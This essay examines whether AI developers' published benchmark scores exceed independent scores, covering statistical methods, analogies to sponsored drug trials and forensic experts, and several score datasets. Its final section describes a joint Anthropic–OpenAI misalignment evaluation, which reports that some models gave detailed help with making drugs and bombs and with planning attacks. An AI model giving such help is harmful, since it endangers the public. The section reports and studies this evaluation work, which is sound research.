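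Even a large and consistent positive gap has two possible explanations. Developers may favour their own models, or outsiders may get less out of every model because their hosts are faulty, their harnesses are plain or they have only a few days. The mean signed gap is the sum of these two effects. Adding more pairs would make the estimate of that sum more precise, but it wouldn't separate the effects.

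The choice of which pairs of scores to compare can also create a directional difference. Disputes that reach the press are mostly ones in which a developer's score looked too high, so an analyst who collected only those would usually find a gap in the developer's favour. A fair sample needs a selection rule, such as "every benchmark that both evaluators ran this year".

### The own-model effect

Separating favour from general generosity requires each developer to test other companies' models as well as its own. Take two developers, A and B, with models a and b. Write q for a model's quality, g for an evaluator's generosity to all models, and d for the extra points that a model gets when its own developer runs the test. The four scores are then:

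| | Model a, made by A | Model b, made by B |
|---|---|---|
| A's tests | qₐ + g_A + d = 80 | q_b + g_A = 70 |
| B's tests | qₐ + g_B = 74 | q_b + g_B + d = 72 |

Subtracting B's score for model a from A's removes the quality of the model and leaves g_A − g_B + d, which is 6 points. The same subtraction for model b leaves g_A − g_B − d, which is −2 points. Subtracting the second result from the first removes the generosity too:

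(Aa − Ba) − (Ab − Bb) = 2d.

Here Aa is A's score for model a, Ba is B's score for model a, and so on. With these numbers, 2d = 6 − (−2) = 8, so the own-model effect, d, is 4 points.

The same four scores show that A generally scores models 2 points higher than B does. They also show that model a is 6 points better than model b, although A reported a lead of 10 points and B a lead of 2.

The 4 points are an average of the two developers' effects, so A might have favoured its model by 8 points and B not at all. A neutral evaluator N who tests both models can separate the two effects, because (Aa − Na) − (Ab − Nb) contains only A's own-model effect. If N scores model a at 73 and model b at 69, A's scores are 7 points higher than N's for model a and 1 point higher for model b, so A's effect is 6 points and B's is 2.

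The method fails if developers copy scores instead of running the tests. Suppose B copies model a's score of 80 from A's announcement. The formula then gives (80 − 80) − (70 − 72) = 2, and the apparent own-model effect shrinks from 4 points to 1. Türkoğlu found that such copying is common, so an analyst would have to remove the copied scores first.

The formula also assumes that an evaluator's generosity adds the same number of points to every model's score, which is often false. OpenAI's Codex harness added 4 points to the largest GPT-5.4 model's score on SWE-Bench Pro and 15 to the smallest one's. If A's harness adds more points to smaller models, and A's model is the smaller of the two, the formula will count the extra points as an own-model effect.

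Scores near the top of the scale cause a similar error, because they have little room to rise. If A's setup multiplies every model's odds of success by 1.5, a model that scores 50% in B's tests will score 60% in A's, and one that scores 90% will score 93.1%. If the weaker model is A's, the formula gives an own-model effect of 3.4 points, even though A treated both models alike. Subtracting log odds instead of percentage points removes this error, because A's setup adds the same amount to both models' log odds.

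Statisticians would fit a mixed-effects model to data covering many developers, AI models and benchmarks. It treats each score as the sum of the benchmark's general level, the AI model's quality, the evaluator's generosity, an own-model effect if the evaluator made the AI model, and random error, and estimates them together. It is "mixed" because it treats the own-model effect as a single number to estimate, but the evaluators' generosities as draws from a common distribution. This stops an evaluator with only three scores from getting an extreme generosity estimate. The analyst can also let the own-model effect differ between companies, or between coding tests and tests of misbehaviour.

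Software can't make up for missing comparisons. If every developer tested only its own models, neither a mixed-effects model nor the mean signed gap could separate generosity from the own-model effect, because the two would always occur together.

### Comparing answers question by question

Two evaluators who used the same questions can learn much more by comparing their results on each question than by comparing total scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for comparing two models. The analyst subtracts one result from the other for each question, then analyses the differences. A hard question lowers both results, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of its difficulty.

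Say that A and B both test model a on 500 questions, and that it answers 400 correctly in A's run and 370 in B's, a gap of 6 points. Treating the scores as unrelated gives the gap a standard error of

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 500),

or about 2.7 points. Now suppose the answers show that the model succeeded only in A's run on 50 questions and only in B's run on 20. It did equally well in both runs on the other 430. The standard error of the gap is then

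√(50 + 20 − 30² / 500) / 500,

or about 1.7 points. The gap was 2.3 standard errors from zero by the first calculation and is 3.6 by the second, with no further testing.

When both evaluations use the same questions, as in the earlier GPQA Diamond example, the error from the choice of questions cancels. The remaining error comes from rerunning the model and from any questions on which one setup helps more than the other. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the rerunning error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, puts the standard error of a paired difference on a test of 164 questions at about 4 points, and at 1 to 2 points with averaging. In one example, a difference between models was 1.7 standard errors from zero with one answer per question, and 3.5 after averaging over five successive training checkpoints.

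Wang and Miller compared different models. Two evaluators of the same model should agree on even more questions, so they would probably gain more from pairing.

The same method can estimate the own-model effect. Each question has four results, one for each combination of evaluator and model, scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The analyst calculates (Aa − Ba) − (Ab − Bb) for every question, averages these values and halves the average. The analyst can then calculate the standard error directly from the spread of the per-question values.

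The individual answers can also reveal the cause of a gap. In the example, an investigator needs to read only the answers to the 70 questions on which the runs disagreed. If 30 of the 50 questions the model missed in B's run ended in a connection error, that fault explains much of the gap.

### How many comparisons it takes

Detecting a small directional difference takes a lot of data. If the four scores in the table have independent errors with a standard deviation of s, the estimate of d has a standard error of s. An effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. In the earlier GPQA Diamond example, s was 1.4 points for single runs, so one run of each combination could reliably detect an own-model effect of about 4 points. Eight runs of each would lower this to about 1.4 points.

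Repeating a benchmark doesn't average out differences in setup, because they stay the same on every run and vary from one benchmark to the next. If each benchmark gives one estimate of d, and these estimates have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting an effect of d points requires (2.8 × 5 / d)² benchmarks. That is about 12 benchmarks for an effect of 4 points, 49 for 2 points, and 196 for 1 point.

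The sign test needs even more data because it ignores the size of the gaps, though this also prevents a single extreme score from dominating the result. If developers' scores are really higher in 75% of matched pairs, about 30 pairs are enough. If they are higher in 60%, the sign test needs about 190 pairs, whereas the mean signed gap would need about 120 if the gaps are normally distributed.

These calculations assume that the comparisons are independent, but a developer's scores usually come from the same team and harness. If four developers contribute ten gaps each, and gaps from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5, the 40 gaps carry about as much information as 7 independent ones (40 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)).

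Ignoring such links makes results look more certain than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, chance alone will produce a gap of at least two reported standard errors between 23% and 42% of the time, instead of 5%. The paper's test used several paraphrases of each question, which were linked in this way, so the analysis resampled whole questions instead of single paraphrases. The equivalent for gaps between evaluators is to resample whole developers, but with only four or five developers the result would still be rough.

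The same paper describes two precautions, adapted from earlier work by Kaplan, that would be useful here. The first is to compare two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, and check that the method finds no difference. Cohere's duplicate entries in Chatbot Arena were a test of this kind. The second is to decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as none.

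The second precaution matters because failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. Suppose evaluators agree beforehand to treat own-model effects of up to 2 points in either direction as negligible, and then measure an effect of 0.5 points. If the standard error is 0.7, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 1.7, so they can conclude that any effect is negligible. If the standard error is 1.4, the interval runs from −1.8 to 2.8, and they can't conclude either that there is an effect or that any effect is negligible.

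### Separating motive from familiarity

A well-measured own-model effect is directional, but self-interest may not be its cause. A's engineers know which settings suit model a, how to provide its tools and what a faulty run looks like. They would probably get a higher score for it than B's engineers even if they had no stake in the result. OpenAI's staff used this kind of knowledge to restore two features that ARC Prize's harness lacked, but they also had a motive to look for such omissions. The formula for d can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of motive.

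Swapping harnesses removes much of the difference in familiarity. Each developer gives the other the software and settings it uses for its own model, and both repeat their tests of the other's model. If the own-model effect disappears, the setup caused it. CAIS did half of this swap when it ran OpenAI's models with Codex, and most of the gap closed. But a swap can't show why a developer chose its setup. If a company had tried 20 harnesses and kept the one that most flattered its model, the effect would still disappear after the swap.

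A neutral operator can also run both developers' setups on both models. Suppose model a scores 79 and model b scores 70 with A's setup, and they score 74 and 71 with B's. Each model does better with its own developer's setup, a by 5 points and b by 1, so the own-model effect is (5 + 1) / 2, or 3 points. The setups therefore account for 3 of the original 4 points. The other point came from how the developers ran them, perhaps because they repeated disappointing runs of their own models, or perhaps by chance.

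Evaluators can prevent that sort of repetition by fixing the protocol in advance. They write down the checkpoint, harness, number of attempts, grading rule and treatment of failed runs, and say which errors they will correct and for which models. The rule on corrections matters most, because it stops developers from correcting only the errors that lower their own models' scores. A fixed protocol doesn't remove the effect of familiarity, because A can write one that happens to suit model a.

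Hiding the models' identities removes the motive to favour one of them, but this is hard to do throughout a test because an engineer may recognise a model from its style, its speed or the form of its tool calls. It also prevents evaluators from using their familiarity with a model to tune its settings. A fully blinded test can therefore separate the effect of motive from that of familiarity only if each model comes with its own developer's settings already in place. Graders are easier to blind, since they need only the answers with the names removed.

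### Drug makers' trials of each other's drugs

Pharmaceutical companies have already produced a version of the crossed comparison by paying for head-to-head trials of their own drugs against competitors' drugs. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) covers 42 reports of such trials for the newer schizophrenia drugs, 33 of which had industry funding.

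For 30 of the sponsored trials, the researchers replaced the drugs' names in the abstract with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and blanked out the doses. Two physicians who didn't know which company had sponsored each trial then judged which drug the abstract favoured. They agreed every time, and they picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. If either drug were equally likely to win, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 times, by the sign test.

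Sponsors might win often even without bias, because companies with better drugs have more reason to pay for trials. Heres and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They grouped 21 reports by the pair of drugs compared and by which of the two makers had paid. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 18 of them, and trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions under different sponsors. California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments* mentions that all five trials funded by Eli Lilly found its olanzapine better than Janssen's risperidone.

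This is a simpler form of the own-model effect, with a winner in place of a score. A sponsor that is generous to all drugs helps both drugs in its trial equally, so its generosity doesn't affect which one wins. Drug quality can't explain why the winner changes with the sponsor either.

Selective publication could explain part of the pattern. If sponsors' drugs won half of all trials, companies would have to withhold eight of every nine losing trials to reach 90% among the published ones. Withholding that many seems unlikely, so selective publication is probably not the whole cause, but a smaller amount could have added to other biases.

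Heres and colleagues also read the full reports, this time knowing the sponsors, and looked for choices that might have helped the sponsor's drug. Competitors tested risperidone at up to 12 mg a day, although studies from the mid-1990s had put the best range at 4 to 8 mg. Higher doses caused more side effects and brought no extra benefit. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which excluded its most effective dose of 20 mg. Some reports gave favourable results in detail and put unfavourable ones in a brief sentence at the end.

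Dosing a competitor's drug badly is very similar to running a competitor's model with a poor harness. A company may do either through ignorance. Heres and colleagues thought most of the biases they found were subtle and that sponsors weren't deliberately misleading anyone. They suggested that a company planning a trial should ask the competitor for its recommended doses. An AI developer could similarly ask the other developer for its harness and settings.

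They also warned that they had no proof that these choices had changed any outcome. Only repeating the trial without the suspect choice could show that, and this would mean recruiting new patients. An AI evaluator can usually rerun the same questions with one setting changed in a few days, so researchers can test the kinds of explanation that remained guesses in the drug trials. But unlike a drug's chemical formula, a model's checkpoint may change between tests.

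The physicians rated the drug companies' abstracts rather than the patients' results, so favourable wording may have contributed to the 90%. The closest comparison in AI is a launch announcement, and the 90% is not an estimate of how often first-party benchmark scores favour the developer. The independent trials were not clearly better than the industry's, since some had as few as nine patients in a group, and Heres and colleagues thought the industry's methods were often superior.

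### An experiment with forensic experts

Drug trials couldn't show whether a sponsor's interest changed anyone's judgment, because no one had assigned that interest at random. Psychologists have done so with expert witnesses. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders from the same case files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

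The experts had two days of training on two standard measures. The PCL-R is a checklist for psychopathy that requires judgments such as whether a person is superficially charming. The Static-99R estimates the risk of reoffending and requires less judgment. Weeks later, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, each expert spent 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent one of the two sides, and then scored up to four offenders. Only four experts guessed that the assignment was a deception.

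On the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about 3 points higher, on a scale that goes up to 40, than those who thought they were working for the defence. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) puts the significant differences at 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations. Static-99R scores differed in the same direction, but by 0.14 to 0.42 standard deviations, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's PCL-R score was more than 6 points higher in 29% of the pairings, compared with fewer than 3% expected from ordinary error.

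The two groups' scores still overlapped widely. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side* (2013) reports that in one case, scores ranged from about 12 to 35 among the prosecution's experts and from about 17 to 34 among the defence's. Nobody could have identified a biased expert from a single score, and only comparing the averages revealed the effect. Any bias among AI evaluators is likely to be detectable only by comparing averages too.

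Real court cases show a larger gap. According to Short, experts for the prosecution and the defence in 23 Texas trials differed by 1.03 standard deviations on the PCL-R. But lawyers and experts choose each other, so some of that gap may have existed before the experts were hired. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution, and they were more opposed to the death penalty than those who would work for anyone. Randomly assigning experts to sides rules out this explanation. Published AI scores don't come from randomly assigned evaluators, since engineers choose their employers and may already believe in the company's approach when they join.

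Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, randomly assigned 159 psychologists and students to the defence, the victim's lawyers or the court, and asked them to judge an accusation of child abuse. The groups did not differ significantly in how credible they rated the accusation (p = 0.060), but they did differ, by a narrow margin of significance, in which evidence they considered most important (p = 0.047).

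Otzipka and Volbert planned for at least 206 participants but couldn't find enough qualified people, so they could easily have missed a small effect. They also found that a structured method for weighing competing explanations made no significant difference. In a smaller experiment with 38 people, Short found that explaining an expert's duty to the court didn't help either. Both results are weak evidence, but they give little support to the idea that a company could remove bias by telling its evaluators to be careful.

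In the 2013 experiment, the side that hired the experts had more effect on the measure that left them more room for judgment. The same is probably true of AI evaluators. If so, own-model effects should be larger on tests where people choose the harness, decide which failed runs to repeat or grade free-form answers than on a multiple-choice exam with a fixed prompt. But harnesses also affect scores more on the first kind of test for purely technical reasons, so finding this pattern in published scores wouldn't prove that motive was the cause.

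The size of the bias in the experts' scores is not a good estimate of its size at AI companies. An AI company's engineers work for it full-time, while the experts had met a lawyer for 15 minutes, which would tend to make the bias larger at AI companies. But software does much of the engineers' scoring, and that would tend to make the bias smaller than it was among experts scoring people from paper files.

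A direct test for AI could copy the experiment's design. Researchers would hire contractors who had never worked on a particular model and give them all the same checkpoint, benchmark and budget. They would tell half the contractors that the model's developer had commissioned the work and the other half that a competitor had. None of the contractors would know the model better than the others, so if the groups' average scores differed by more than chance would explain, the difference would have to come from who they thought they were working for.

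## Whether developers' scores exceed outside scores on average

Matched pairs of published scores can show whether developers' scores are higher than outside scores on average, but not why. In the collections with usable figures, developers' scores average about 1 point higher on a single science test and 5 points higher across 15 benchmarks. A much larger collection shows that scores often disagree, but not whose are higher.

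### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight companies' models with the scores from its own runs. For each company, it used the best-performing model released between 2023 and 2025 among those it had tested. Most of the published scores came from the companies' papers, blog posts and documentation.

| Model | Published score | Independent score | Gap in points | Standard error | z |
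|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

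The last column, z, is each gap divided by the standard error of the independent score. No gap is close to statistical significance, which requires a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. Epoch AI concluded that "systematic over-estimation is rare". It noted that a developer could inflate its score by having the model answer each question many times and counting the most common answer, but found no evidence of this.

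These tests can't support a conclusion that broad. With a typical standard error of 2.7 points, a gap has to exceed 5.3 points to be statistically significant. If every developer's score were really 1.1 points too high, each test would detect the gap only about 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false positive rate. Eight separate tests could detect one badly inflated score, but they would probably miss a small gap common to all the developers.

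Pooling the models is a better way to look for a common gap. Mistral has to be left out, because it published no score of its own and Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's figure that the company had endorsed. Six of the other seven gaps are positive, and the mean is 1.1 points. The standard error of that mean is the square root of the sum of the seven squared errors, divided by seven:

√(2.8² + 3.2² + 2.6² + 2.2² + 2.0² + 2.7² + 3.2²) / 7 = 1.02.

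This gives a pooled z of about 1.1 and a 95% interval from −0.9 to 3.1 points. The sign test gives a 12.5% probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to one. These figures give no good evidence of a gap, but they make a common gap of 5 points on this test very unlikely.

However, the published standard errors are wrong for this z-test because they include error from the choice of questions, which cancels because the developers used the same questions. For a single run of GPT-5 on 198 questions, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.6 points, which covers both the choice of questions and the variation between runs. The table gives 2.2. If Epoch AI averaged eight runs, the variation between runs would contribute at most 2.6/√8, or 0.9 points, so the 2.2 must include the choice of questions. The other models' standard errors are also between three-quarters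 of the single-run figure and all of it. The z-test also has an error in the opposite direction, because it ignores the noise in the developer's score.

The first problem seems to be the larger one, because the seven gaps vary so little. Their standard deviation is only 1.0 point. If each gap had an independent error of 2 to 3 points, they would be this close together less than 1% of the time. If we instead estimate the noise from their actual spread, the mean gap has a standard error of 0.4 points and a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.1 points (p ≈ 0.02). The data therefore give some evidence of a small gap in the developers' favour, although eight separate tests of the same data found none.

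This evidence is fragile. Including Mistral's endorsed figure lowers the mean to 0.7 points and raises p to about 0.3. On the other hand, choosing each company's best model by the independent scores would favour models whose independent scores were high by chance, and so slightly understate the gap.

If a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a developer would gain about 1 point by running the test two or three times and publishing the best result. An outsider could lose a point through minor faults in its connection to the model. The seven gaps are too few and too small to distinguish between these explanations.

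### A 5-point average over 194 pairs

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) reports a much larger difference. Across 194 matched pairs on 15 benchmarks, developers' scores were 5.0 points higher than outside scores on average, with a 95% interval from 3.51 to 6.55. Sam Donahue carried out the project as a fellow of SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. The citation provided in *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) names no journal or conference. He mainly wanted to know how far Chinese models trail American ones, and whether exaggerated scores distort that comparison.

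SPAR's *How We Built This* describes a project that took 2,315 developers' scores from LLM Stats, which collects them from papers and announcements, and 5,031 outside scores from Artificial Analysis. It added 353 scores of both kinds from Epoch AI's database. These sources often use different names for the same model or benchmark, so the project used a language model to group the names. When the model's confidence in a match was below 85%, the project repeated the judgment three times with increasing randomness and accepted the match only if all three answers agreed.

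The project then checked whether each pair matched in model, benchmark version and testing method. It rated a pair Gold if all three matched, Silver if one was uncertain and Bronze if the methods clearly differed. When the sources didn't record the method, a language model judged whether the methods matched. SPAR describes the 194 pairs as having passed all three checks, but doesn't give a separate average for each rating. That breakdown would be useful, because if the gap nearly vanished among the Gold pairs, differences in method would explain most of it.

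The width of the interval implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. SPAR reports that the distribution is skewed towards large positive gaps, so a minority of pairs may account for much of the average. For example, if four-fifths of the pairs had an average gap of 1.1 points, as on GPQA Diamond, the rest would need to average about 21 points for the overall mean to be 5.

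The project's own example fits this pattern. MiMo-V2-Flash scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. In a caption, SPAR calls this 0.2-point gap "typical of the overall mean", which can't be right if the mean is 5.0. The caption may be left over from an earlier version of the analysis, but the discrepancy is a reason for some caution about the headline figure.

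The interval is probably also too narrow. Each of the 15 benchmarks has about 13 pairs, and pairs on the same benchmark are likely to have similar gaps because the outside evaluator used the same setup for all of them. If the published interval treats the pairs as independent, but their gaps have a correlation of 0.3 within a benchmark, the correct interval would run from about 1.7 to 8.3 points, which is still above zero.

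Chinese and American developers' gaps did not differ significantly (p = 0.29). Donahue elsewhere gives p = 0.13 for what seems to be the same comparison, perhaps from another version of the data. The data give only weak support to SPAR's conclusion that "no region is uniquely untrustworthy". Even if half the pairs came from each country, a standard deviation of 11 points would make it hard to detect a difference of less than about 4 points, which is nearly as large as the average gap.

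SPAR reports that an audit of the project found 27 problems with its method, the most serious being how it chose among variants of a model, converted scores to a common scale and set the cut-off for outliers. It relied on one language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to verify the matches, so asking three times would not catch an error that the model makes consistently. SPAR also acknowledges that it can't detect whether a developer trained its model on the test questions.

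### Disagreements without a direction

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled the largest collection to show what information is missing from published evaluations. It has over 100,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Reuel and Hardy, who both worked on it, had told Forlini they suspected developers of favouring their own models.

Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark. Results that came only from developers made up 15.1% on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones. Most of the 98.2% must therefore be outsiders' tests on benchmarks where the developer reported no score for the model, so the figure doesn't mean that 98% of developers' claims are unchecked.

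Reuel and colleagues give two very different figures for how often evaluators' scores differ by more than 5% of the scale. The first is 7.2%, or about 65 of the roughly 900 combinations (1.8% of the total) for which several parties had reported scores. The second is 51.9%, or 94 of 181 "metric groups", in which more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model on the same benchmark.

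The second figure is the better guide to how often comparable scores disagree, because many of the 900 combinations probably contain no two scores on the same measure. The 94 groups outnumber the 65 combinations, presumably because one combination can contain several measures.

Neither figure shows whether developers' scores were higher on average. If the gaps averaged zero with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, 52% would still exceed 5 points in one direction or the other. A group can also consist of scores from two outside organisations. This is probably common, because only 180 of the roughly 900 combinations appear to have both a developer's score and an outsider's.

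The threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a test with 30 questions, each question is worth 3.3 points, so a difference of two questions between two evaluators' results exceeds the threshold. On GPQA Diamond, the difference would have to be 10 questions.

The collection is more informative about settings. For the 180 combinations with both a developer's score and an outside score, Reuel and colleagues checked the records for basic facts needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature and maximum answer length. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these facts on average, and the developers' contained none. For agent benchmarks, no record in the collection included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

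Some developers may have published their settings in a document that the collection's software didn't capture, so the 0.0% figure probably makes developers look more secretive than they are. But SPAR's project had a similar problem, because it relied on a site that collects scores from announcements. If most of its 194 pairs also lacked the developer's settings, a language model must have guessed whether the methods matched, and the average would include many comparisons between different setups.

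### A larger set of matched scores

In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) matched 824 scores from Artificial Analysis with developers' scores for the same model and benchmark, more than four times as many pairs as the SPAR project had. They do not report the average gap, because they were studying how to combine benchmarks into one ranking without counting the same test twice.

Their rankings can't show the average gap either. Before combining scores, the method fits a separate curve to each source's results on each benchmark, relating a model's general ability to its expected score. If developers' scores on a test were all 5 points too high, the developers' curve for that test would be higher, but the ranking would hardly change.

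Anyone with both sets of scores could calculate the signed gaps. However, Lin and Lin dropped any developer-reported score that differed by more than 5 points between documents for the same model and benchmark. This was sensible for their purpose, but it may have removed some of the most disputed results and so hidden some of the disagreement.

The paper also shows that two scores matched by benchmark may not be comparable. Of the 148 benchmarks in the developers' data, 38 had unresolved differences in version or settings, and these accounted for 1,750 of the 5,371 scores. Two scores on the programming test LiveCodeBench may cover problems from different months, and one score on the science-coding test SciCode may count whole problems while another counts parts of problems. Scores on the other benchmarks may still differ in prompts, harnesses or computing budgets.

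### Published scores compared with other prompts

Another way to check whether published scores are unusually favourable is to vary only the prompt, keeping the model and test the same. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) did this in *One prompt is not enough* for six small embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. Such models often accept a short instruction describing the task. The standard benchmark, MTEB, uses a single instruction for each task, supplied by whoever contributed the task or the model.

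Kostiuk and Enevoldsen had language models write about 40 alternative instructions for each of 11 tasks, checked them by hand, and ran the six models with all of them. For most of the models, the published score was above the median of these runs more often than below it. This fits the suspicion that developers publish results from an instruction that worked well, though Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that someone could do so without meaning to mislead.

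Published scores for the BGE models were clear exceptions on three tasks, including one on the sentiment of tweets. They were near the bottom of the range, and a few were far below it. A user who tried even a few instructions could gain up to 10 points, so the models' developers had apparently passed up an easy improvement.

The choice of instruction can also affect rankings. One of the BGE models rose from fifth place to third when it used its best instruction for every task and the other five models kept their defaults. But the developer didn't always choose the default, and a model may do better with the published wording because its training used similar wording. The models had at most 0.6 billion parameters and may be more sensitive to wording than large chatbots.

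### What could account for the 5 points

The results for GPQA Diamond and for the 15 benchmarks are compatible, because GPQA Diamond allows little variation in setup. On other tests, better elicitation by the developer, mismatched settings and selective coverage could each increase the average gap between developers' scores and outside scores.

Elicitation could have a large effect on agent test scores. The Center for AI Safety's SWE-Bench Pro scores for three GPT-5.4 models averaged 12.8 points below OpenAI's with a generic harness, but only 2.3 points below with OpenAI's own harness. If elicitation caused a 12.8-point gap in one-third of SPAR's pairs and the rest had a 1.1-point gap, the overall mean gap would be 5.0 points.

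One-third may be too high a share for agent tests. In the Artificial Analysis data that Lin and Lin downloaded in September 2026, four of the 14 benchmarks tested agents, and the share of pairs on these tests may be smaller. The 12.8-point gap also comes from one developer and one benchmark. Still, agent tests could plausibly account for half or more of the average gap. For instance, if they made up one-sixth of the pairs, they would raise the mean from 1.1 to about 3 points.

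Mismatched reasoning settings could explain much of the remaining gap. Artificial Analysis lists each setting separately, while a developer may publish only its best result. In the same September data, Claude Fable 5.1 has an overall rating of 65.7 at maximum effort and 60.5 at medium effort, while GPT-6 Astra has 61.2 and 59.2. Comparing a developer's maximum-effort score with an outsider's medium-effort score could therefore create a gap of several points even if both tested the model perfectly.

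This kind of mismatch can also understate the gap between developers' and outside scores. The audit of the SPAR project found a bias towards reasoning variants, so the project may sometimes have paired a developer's score for a model that answers immediately with an outsider's score for one that reasons first.

Selective coverage means that developers report the benchmarks on which their models did well. Developers have plenty of choice, since the 5,371 scores that Lin and Lin collected cover only 10.3% of the possible pairings of their 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks. Many scores are missing for other reasons, because a benchmark may be newer than the model or test something that the model can't do.

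Reporting only the best results doesn't automatically create a gap with outsiders, because a model that is really good at a test should do well in anyone's hands. The gap comes from the part of the score that the outsider won't reproduce. Suppose that a developer publishes the better half of its results, judged by how far each exceeds expectations. If the model's real strengths vary across tests with a standard deviation of 5 points and chance adds an error of 1.4 points, the published scores will be too high by

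0.8 × 1.4² / √(1.4² + 5²),

or about 0.3 points. The 0.8 is how far the better half of a normal distribution lies above its mean, in standard deviations.

The result is quite different if setups also matter. Let the developer's setup help on some tests and hurt on others, relative to the outsider's, with an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The developer will then tend to publish results from tests on which its setup happened to help, and the overstatement becomes

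0.8 × (1.4² + 5²) / √(1.4² + 5² + 5²),

or about 3 points. Selective coverage could therefore account for over half of the average gap, but only by turning differences in setup that favour nobody into a directional difference.

Lin and Lin tested a related effect on BIG-bench, an older collection of benchmarks for which they had nearly all the scores. They hid three-quarters of the scores and used the rest to predict how models would rank on other tests. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.17 when they hid scores at random and 0.11 when they were more likely to keep high scores. This shows that selective reporting can mislead readers about which model is better, but it doesn't show how selectively developers report.

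These estimates overlap, so they can't simply be added together, but they could easily account for the 4 points between the two averages. The remaining 1 point is also uncertain. Because GPQA Diamond is easy to check, results on it may understate any favouritism on other tests.

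## What developers found when they tested each other's models

To separate favouritism from the effects of outsiders' weaker setups, developers need to test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in June and July 2025 and published their findings on 27 August. Neither company reported that its own models were clearly better, which is mildly reassuring. But the companies didn't design the exercise to detect favouritism, and nobody can calculate from the results how much, if at all, either company favoured its own models.

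### How the exercise worked

Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models and, for comparison, on their own. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes OpenAI's. Most were tests for misalignment, which here means a tendency to take harmful or unwanted actions when the opportunity arises.

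Both companies tested six models that were already on sale: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer immediately, while o3 and o4-mini reason privately first. The testers used the interfaces the companies offer to programmers, so the findings may not apply to the ChatGPT and Claude apps, which add their own instructions and filters. Each company also loosened some external filters that would have blocked the other's tests.

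Anthropic tested the Claude models with their private reasoning switched off, while OpenAI left it on for most tests. In one group of tests, OpenAI found that Opus 4 behaved worse with reasoning than without it. A disagreement between the two reports about Opus 4 could therefore be due entirely to this difference in settings.

The companies exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings. This is good practice, but it may also have encouraged politeness. Each company knew the other would soon publish a report on its models, so neither had much to gain from being harsh.

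### What Anthropic found

Bowman and colleagues had an auditor conduct most of the conversations. The auditor was a version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to help without refusing. They gave it 250 starting instructions, and it played the user, inventing files, tool results and employers as it went along. It held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 was also the judge, scoring each transcript for traits such as willingness to help with misuse, and staff read some of the transcripts. The absolute scores mean little because they depend on which situations the auditor explored, but Bowman and colleagues thought that clear differences between models were usually real.

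On most of the tests, OpenAI's o3 was about as well aligned as Anthropic's best models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially when the system prompt encouraged them to comply. They gave detailed help with making drugs and bombs and with planning terrorist attacks, often after a simple direct request. Opus 4 did many of the same things, but it resisted more and often needed a more elaborate pretext. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

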